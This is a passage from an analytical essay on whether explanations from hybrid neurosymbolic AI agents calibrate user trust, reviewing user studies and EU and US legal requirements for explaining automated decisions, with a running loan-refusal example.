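In all six scenarios, the agent acted sensibly and its beliefs were true. Under these conditions, any text that raises trust looks like a good explanation, even a bare claim that the agent is reliable. Calibrated trust also has to fall when the agent is wrong, but no participant saw an agent make a mistake, so the scenarios could not test this.

A small change to the mixer scenario would have tested this. Suppose the description says there is a mixer at the back of the cupboard, but the robot explains that it mixes by hand "because I do not have a mixer." This explanation reveals a false belief, so people who read it should be less confident in the robot than people who don't. If they are more confident, the explanation is making their trust less justified.

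Contrastive explanations could do badly on such a test, because they can leave out the mistaken belief. In the charging scenario, only the full explanation mentions the low battery. If the drone had misread a full battery as low, the contrastive explanation, which tended to earn more trust, would not have revealed the mistake.

Winikoff mentions one study that included collisions and near misses, in which Omeiza and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of autonomous driving. People who received contrastive explanations did not understand the vehicle significantly better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were better at assigning accountability for the incident. This would help an accident investigator, but a passenger has to decide whether to rely on the car before knowing whether there will be an incident.

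### Rules, charts and sentences

The format of an explanation may matter less than what it tells people. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary egg-cooking machine until it produced a soft-boiled egg. An optimiser, a program that searches for good settings by learning from those it has already tried, suggested starting values. Participants had up to five attempts at each of six eggs and saw the result of every attempt.

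Each person worked with only the suggested values for part of the experiment. For the rest, they also had an explanation in one of three formats: a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. The rules listed the settings to leave alone and gave a range of values for each of the others. For the short text, GPT-4 turned the same information into sentences, which the researchers checked by hand.

With an explanation in any of the three formats, people succeeded more often, needed fewer attempts and reported better understanding, without finding the task more demanding. The three formats had similar effects.

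However, the explanations contained useful information that the suggested values did not. Telling someone that only two settings are worth changing, and by how much, gives them more advice as well as a reason for it. Participants could also try a suggestion and see how the egg turned out, so they did not have to rely on trust in the optimiser, whereas a loan officer can't try different decisions on the same application to see which works best.

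### Concepts that are sometimes wrong

The most informative trial for a hybrid agent would show people a trace in which the reasoning is valid but a concept is wrong, for example when the bank's document reader misreads good payslips. Two queries on arXiv and one on PubMed found no such trial with explicit rules, but a search this short could easily have missed one.

The closest matches use concept bottleneck models, which turn concepts into a verdict with a learned formula rather than written rules. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a combined 705 participants. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they sorted photographs of sparrows into two species, with concepts such as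 "striped chest" and "white throat".

Each person judged ten items. The model was right about eight and wrong about two, and participants did not learn during the experiment which predictions were wrong. One group had no help, a second saw only the model's prediction, a third also saw its six concepts, and a fourth could change the concepts and watch the prediction update.

| Participants had | Emails: accuracy | Sparrows: accuracy | Sparrows: model right | Sparrows: model wrong |
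|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Concepts they could change | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures follow from the others, because every participant saw eight right predictions and two wrong ones. They could be off by up to five points because of rounding.

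Each item had only two possible answers, so anyone who got an item wrong when the model was also wrong had given the model's answer. The error rate on those items therefore measures overreliance. For the emails, it was 45% among people who saw only the prediction and 32% among people who also saw the concepts (p = 0.047). Both groups accepted about 87% of the correct predictions, so reliance was better calibrated among people who saw the concepts. These results are the most direct evidence in these trials that visible concepts can reduce overreliance.

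This is not strong evidence, though. The p-value is only just below 0.05, and Bogani and colleagues report that the group that could change the concepts saw the same information but did not improve significantly on the misjudged emails.

The sparrow results also run counter to the email results. People without help were right about roughly 69% of the birds that the model got wrong. Seeing the model's prediction lowered this to about 55%, and seeing the concepts as well did not raise it again. The concepts seem to have made people agree with the model slightly more often, whether it was right or wrong. Each group made only about 170 judgements on birds the model got wrong, so chance alone could produce a difference of around ten points. The results therefore show only that the benefit found with emails did not appear here.

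This may be because most people know what a suspicious email looks like. If the model flags an ordinary message as fraudulent because it asks for a reply, they can see that this is a poor reason. But few people know which sparrow has a white throat, so most can confirm that a bird has one without knowing whether the model's prediction follows from it.

Bogani and colleagues draw a somewhat different conclusion, recommending these models for unfamiliar tasks with concepts that are easy to identify, because changing concepts seemed to help only in the sparrow experiment. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding these people raises the group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than the 79% with the prediction alone.

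But this compares the more active members of one group with everyone in another. People who click on concepts probably also look harder at the birds. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with the emails, so effort can't be the whole explanation. This supports their case only slightly, because extra effort may help more when the answer is visible in a photograph. A fairer test would require everyone in the group to review the concepts.

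People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. For the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. They still left at least two-thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged. Some may have noticed a mistake and overruled the prediction without correcting the concept, so these figures don't measure how many errors people missed.

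The trust questionnaires showed almost none of this. Average trust did not differ significantly in either experiment between the groups that had help from the model. On one of the eight questions, people who had changed concepts were less inclined than the prediction-only group to agree that the model could do better than a novice. They may have lost some confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, which would be reasonable.

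These experiments also don't isolate the case where a concept is wrong but every later step is right. Bogani and colleagues selected items by whether the model's final prediction was right, and did not systematically vary the accuracy of its concepts. A wrong prediction could therefore come from a wrong concept or from a formula that weighted correct concepts badly.

### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

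Experts might be better at spotting a wrong concept. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model showed concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", which the experts could change. Its diagnosis was right for 70% of the images.

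The experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis 82% of the time when they left the concepts alone and 66% of the time when they changed a concept. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helps people calibrate their trust, because 66% is closer to the model's accuracy. But an agreement rate close to the model's accuracy doesn't show that the experts rejected the diagnoses that were wrong. They may also have changed concepts mostly on images where they already doubted the model. Experts who changed at least one concept were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who never did.

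The experts' corrections tended to make the concepts more accurate but usually did not improve the model's own diagnosis, because the learned layers that turned concepts into a diagnosis did not weight them as the experts expected. Correct written rules avoid this problem if the user corrects every concept.

Furby and colleagues also ran a larger trial in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. Half had a model that gave the best move about 99% of the time, and the other half had one that did so about 81% of the time because it had been trained on cards with a different design. Some players saw only the suggested move, while others also saw concepts such as the total value of their hand.

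Showing players the concepts raised their accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one. Each group had only 13 people, and the combined result was just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Letting players change the concepts as well brought no significant further gain.

Blackjack is a very favourable case because players can check the total by looking at the cards. They seem to have done this, since they changed fewer and fewer correct concepts as the games went on but kept correcting wrong ones at about the same rate. However, showing the concepts also made people agree with both models more often. Furby and colleagues don't report agreement separately for good and bad suggestions, so the gain in accuracy could again come partly from more agreement.

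An error in a trace affects trust mainly when somebody notices it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested this by inserting errors into reasoning written by language models. Readers who flagged an error reported much lower trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people who had read reasoning without errors. The error in the bank's trace would be even harder to notice, because "income was not verified, so the bank refused the loan" contains no bad step to flag, and the officer would have to open the payslips to find the mistake.

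### The claim that inspectable reasoning reduces overreliance

Scaraggi and colleagues write that people who can inspect a system's reasoning make more informed decisions about whether to accept its advice, which reduces both overreliance and underreliance. They cite no trial for this, so it is an argument about what neurosymbolic systems should make possible. They do cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and performance losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones.

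The argument that inspectable reasoning reduces overreliance assumes that users will read the trace, recognise a wrong symbol and then reject the prediction. The sparrow and email experiments give reason to doubt the first two steps, since about a third of the people who could change concepts never did so, and most wrong concepts went uncorrected. In the email experiment, people who saw the concepts accepted fewer wrong predictions, which gives the argument some support. But showing the concepts did not have this effect in the sparrow experiment, so inspectable reasoning does not by itself reliably reduce overreliance.

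Better evidence is scarce partly because relatively few neurosymbolic researchers study explanation. Of the 167 publications in Colelough and Regli's review, which Rombach and colleagues cite, only 28% (about 47) dealt with explainability, compared with 63% for learning and inference. The number with user trials is probably much smaller, because a paper can deal with explainability without showing an explanation to any users.

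Some hybrid agents already make proposals for professionals to review. Scaraggi and colleagues describe one, studied by Parikh and colleagues, that helps staff decide which cancer patients are eligible for a clinical trial. Language models extract facts such as cancer stage from medical records, and the system arranges these facts under the trial's inclusion and exclusion rules. The reviewer can then check each fact against the record, which is much easier than judging a verdict of "eligible" given without supporting facts.

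Published results for this kind of work mostly concern accuracy and speed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports a randomized study by Guido and colleagues in which people working with AI screened cancer patients as accurately as people working by hand, in much less time. Because the study compared AI help with no AI help, it can't show what the explanations contributed.

*Agentic systems in computational pathology* summarises a larger evaluation by Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues, in which a neurosymbolic system proposed 23,912 matches between patients and trials. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 of them (75%), so they did not accept everything, but we can't tell from these numbers how many of the confirmed matches were wrong. If a match counts as correct because an oncologist confirmed it, every case of overreliance counts as a success for the system. To measure overreliance,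 a second team would have to check the confirmed matches without seeing the system's proposals. To find out whether the trace helps, some of the first reviewers would have to work without it.

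## What laws and regulators ask of an explanation

A bank may be legally required to explain why it refused a loan, whether or not explanations help people notice mistakes. The law sets who can ask for an explanation, what it must contain and what the applicant can do if the decision was wrong. The hypothetical bank's letter, which says only that the bank refused the loan because income was not verified, would satisfy some laws but not others.

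### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The main right to an explanation in the European Union comes from its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 protects people from solely automated company decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

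A company might try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve each automated result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment (case C-634/21), which concerned a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By similar reasoning, Article 22 probably still applies to the bank's agent if a loan officer confirms every refusal because the queue is long, but it might not if the officer checks the payslips and regularly overturns the agent's decisions.

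In the leading case on what an explanation must contain, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, the company had also not given sufficient reasons why it could not provide that information. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the CJEU what the company should disclose.

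In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the CJEU ruled that the customer can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data (quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula, an algorithm or a list of detailed steps would not comply, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a contrastive explanation.

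For a hybrid agent, the word "actually" in effect means that the explanation must be faithful. The bank's friendlier letter would fail, however plausible it sounded, because it blamed a mismatch between payslips and deposits that nobody had checked for. The explanation must also be concise, so a complete symbolic trace can fail too. If the agent applied 200 rules, the bank would have to select the steps that mattered to the applicant rather than send her a 40-page proof.

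The ruling also provides a way to check a disputed explanation. According to Mondaq, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. This could matter a lot for a learned component, because the applicant cannot compare a bank's description of its document reader with the reader itself.

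The bank's curt letter would probably not satisfy Article 15(1)(h), even if the document reader had been right. It states the condition that triggered the rule, but does not say that a program read the scans or which documents it used. A better letter might say:

> A computer program read your three payslips and your bank statement and could not verify your income from them. We refuse every loan in that situation. If the program had accepted your documents, we would not have refused your loan under this rule. You can ask a member of staff to look at the documents.

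This letter would be accurate even if the reader had misread good payslips. The bank could therefore meet its duty to explain and still have refused the loan by mistake. To correct the mistake, the applicant would have to use other rights, such as contesting the decision under Article 22 or asking the bank to correct inaccurate personal data under Article 16. The better letter helps her by showing where the error might be, but it doesn't say whether the scan was blurred or the layout unfamiliar. The ruling doesn't settle whether a company must find out why a neural network produced a particular output.

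Directive (EU) 2023/2225, a newer law specifically on consumer loans, applies from 20 November 2026. It lets consumers ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view and have the lender review the decision. This applies even if the assessment is only partly automated, so the bank could not avoid the duty by saying that a loan officer was involved. The review would probably help an applicant with good payslips more than the explanation would, since somebody would have to look at her case again.

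In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. One would let companies make fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them instead. Another would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might use the second change to refuse a request from an applicant who wants an explanation in order to sue. The proposed amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

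### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, including credit assessment, employment and education. The Act distinguishes between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it, so a bank that builds and uses its own loan agent is both.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that enables the people overseeing the system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

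Under either article, the loan officer would need more than "income not verified". She would need to know that the phrase reports a network's output, how often the network is wrong, and which kinds of document lead to more errors. She would also need a practical way to overturn the verdict. But the Act sets no maximum for overreliance. Even if a provider gave her all this information and an override button, she might still confirm most of the wrong refusals, because explanations did little to improve people's decisions in experiments.

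These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Papers from before the change, including Rombach and colleagues', often give 2 August 2026.

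Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

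It is less clear when people can use this right. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. According to a Council of the EU working paper on the original proposal, no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. On this reading, Article 86 covers no systems until 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists credit assessment, but this argument is weaker because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed.

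Some applicants may have to wait even longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to a high-risk system in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the bank starts using its agent in 2027 and does not change its design, an applicant it refuses in 2029 may have no rights under Article 86. An applicant's rights could also depend on whether retraining the document reader counts as a significant change.

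Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In an opinion piece written shortly before the Act became law, AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 can be useful, although its added value is questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. It is most clearly useful for decisions that a person makes with help from an AI system, since these may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. For consumer loans, the new credit directive already provides much of the same right. Article 86 may therefore matter more to job applicants whom an employer rejects after an AI system has ranked them.

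The Act does not say in detail what a "clear and meaningful" explanation contains. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" in the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply to the Act. BEUC wants the explanation to cover the purpose of the system, the specific data it used and how it reached the outcome. It also wants the explanation to tell people enough to recognise a possible breach of the Act, such as poor validation or a lack of human oversight, and to complain about it.

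The bank's curt letter would probably fail under Article 86 because it omits the AI system's role. The longer letter would probably pass on a narrow interpretation, even if the reader was wrong. BEUC's interpretation would require more if, for example, the bank had never tested the reader on payslips like the applicant's. BEUC is an advocacy group describing what the law should require, and it warns that the right could become "a purely formal obligation" without official guidelines. The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but they concern which systems count as high-risk rather than what an explanation must contain.

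Having readable rules does not exempt a hybrid agent from legal requirements. The Omnibus adds a list of technology codes, which organisations that certify AI systems must use to describe what they are competent to assess. Symbolic AI and expert systems share one code, while machine learning has several, depending on whether the system processes text, images or other data. A hybrid medical device would presumably need an organisation competent in both kinds of technology, and the list does not reduce the requirements the device must meet.

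### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing internal policy or a low score on the lender's scoring system is not enough.

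The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. This duty is narrower than the one in the GDPR because it requires the main reasons but not an account of the procedure.

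Regulation B's sample form lists "Unable to verify income" as a reason for refusal. The bank's curt letter gives almost the same reason, so it would probably satisfy the regulation if the document reader was right. It might well do so even if the document reader was wrong, since the bank did refuse the loan because its verification failed. The applicant could object that the true reason was a misreading of good payslips, but the bank could reply that it does not have to explain how the verification failed.

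A reasoning shortcut would put the bank in a worse position. Suppose its network outputs "income not verified" for every temporary worker, as in the earlier example. A temporary worker's type of job would then count against her, and the sample form lists that reason separately as "Temporary or irregular employment". Her letter would match the symbolic trace exactly but give an inaccurate reason.

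The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied it to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 says that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 adds that a lender cannot pick the closest entry on the sample form if that entry does not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm a circular's current status before citing it. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary, so it does not depend on the circulars.

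### Software whose basis a clinician can review

In American medical law, an explanation can determine whether software needs authorisation. Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in guidance it reissued in January 2026. It expects developers to describe the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence, among other things, in language the intended user can understand.

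This is a strong incentive to build explainable software, but many hybrid agents cannot benefit from it because another condition excludes software that analyses medical images or signals. If a neural network reads an X-ray and written rules then recommend a treatment, the software remains a medical device however clear the rules are. A program like MYCIN, which applies rules to facts the doctor types in, has a better chance of qualifying. Software that uses a language model to extract facts from a patient's notes falls between these two cases. A doctor could review the basis for its recommendations only if she could compare each fact with the notes.

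The FDA doesn't regulate loans, but its condition is a useful standard for the loan officer. The words "Income not verified" would let her review the basis for the refusal only if they appeared next to the payslips, where she could catch the reader's mistake. Of the legal requirements discussed here, this one comes closest to Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the advice.

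### Machine learning in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operation. A developer should identify who needs an explanation and for what purpose. Explanations used during operation should be clear, arrive in time, have the right level of detail, and help the user judge whether the system's output is appropriate.

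The paper also sets objectives for reporting the learned component's reliability. The system should indicate how confident it is in an output and monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions the developer designed it for. These objectives are non-binding guidance, and they concentrate on machine learning, leaving systems that combine it with symbolic reasoning to later work. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The European Parliament and Council have also required the Commission to take account of the AI Act's high-risk requirements in a wider range of aviation rules, while keeping the existing certification system.

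These objectives would require the loan agent to do more than state that income was not verified. It would also have to warn the officer if the scan was too blurred or the layout too unlike the payslips in the reader's design specification. These warnings would reveal two of the possible causes of the mistaken refusal, but they would not help if the reader misread an ordinary payslip with high confidence.

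### What courts and regulators have accepted

Meeting a legal duty to explain does not guarantee that a regulator will approve a system or that a court will uphold its decisions. There is little published evidence that explanations have changed such outcomes, and the best-known cases do not involve a symbolic trace from a hybrid agent.

Companies can lose a case by explaining too little, as Dun & Bradstreet did in Austria. The court was not deciding whether the credit assessment was right, so the case doesn't show that a good explanation would have persuaded it on that point.

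In a 2017 American case, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, teachers challenged a secret statistical model that the district used to evaluate them. The judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district later settled. The teachers needed the data and calculations to find errors, and a written account of the model's general logic would not have been enough. A hybrid agent's trace could partly meet this need by letting someone rerun the rules, but they would also need a way to check the concepts.

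The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a system with much less explanation in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the defendant could not see how the tool weighted his answers. The court allowed judges to use such scores if they received written warnings about the tool's limitations and did not treat the score as decisive. It relied on human judgement to compensate for the missing explanation, but the experiments on overreliance give some reason to doubt how well this works.

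Medical regulators often rely on testing. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The agency's main evidence was a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, which measured how often the program was right. An explanation of an individual result could not have shown this. The program correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not.

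A regulator can also ask for explanations without accepting them as a substitute for other controls. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft AI annex to the EU's rules for manufacturing medicines for consultation. For critical uses, the draft requires developers to test a model on independent data and record which features contributed to its results. It also says they should not use language models for critical tasks. If classifying the severity of a contamination counted as critical, the draft would rule out the language model in the drug-manufacturing example, even with a perfect record of the process around it.

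### Whether symbolic records ease approval

The case for symbolic records is strongest where regulators check that a company followed a procedure. In drug manufacturing, the person who investigates a problem must not also approve the remedy. Rombach and colleagues propose building such requirements into the process model, so that the software cannot skip an approval or carry out steps in the wrong order. Preventing a violation is better than detecting it because, as they point out, in some regulated processes a violation is itself a regulatory finding, even if a monitoring system catches it afterwards. The process record could also save inspectors the time of reconstructing who approved what from emails.

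Guo and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems need symbolic reasoning to be properly auditable. They write that an approximate explanation that obscures a model's true decision boundary is "legally insufficient". The Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not support such a general claim. The CJEU required the company to explain the procedure it actually applied, but it also rejected complex formulas and detailed lists of steps. A short, truthful summary would therefore meet the requirement, while an exact account of the computation might not.

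Neither work provides evidence that a regulator approved a system sooner or more readily because it kept a symbolic trace. The scheme that Rombach and colleagues describe is still a proposal. Guo and colleagues searched three databases and selected 150 papers that proposed or tested technical ways to verify, trace or correct a system. Their criteria did not include whether a regulator had accepted the result.

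The main objection is that a symbolic record documents the procedure without showing that the decision was correct. Guo and colleagues make a similar criticism of two widely used frameworks for managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 42001 and one from the American standards institute NIST. The frameworks check that a company has a process for managing risk, but not that its system's decisions are right. Guo and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which superficial checks of this kind replace a technical audit.

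A symbolic trace is open to the same criticism if the auditor checks nothing else. Rombach and colleagues accept that a process engine can confirm that an activity took place and that its output has the right format, but not that the content is adequate. They add that format checks are easy to verify but catch few errors, while a condition such as "the remedy addresses the root cause" would catch serious ones but cannot be verified by formal methods alone. The AI Act also treats logging and accuracy as separate requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 12 and 15.

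Suppose an auditor reviews 600 refusals that the bank's agent based on the concept "income not verified". Every trace is valid, but the document reader was wrong in 60 cases. The auditor would not find these errors by reading the traces. She would have to compare the payslips with the reader's output. If she did this for a random sample of 100 files, she could expect to find about ten errors.

The traces would still make her work easier. She could use them to identify the 600 files to sample from, and rerun the rule on the recorded concepts to confirm that the software applied it correctly. She could then spend her time on the payslips.
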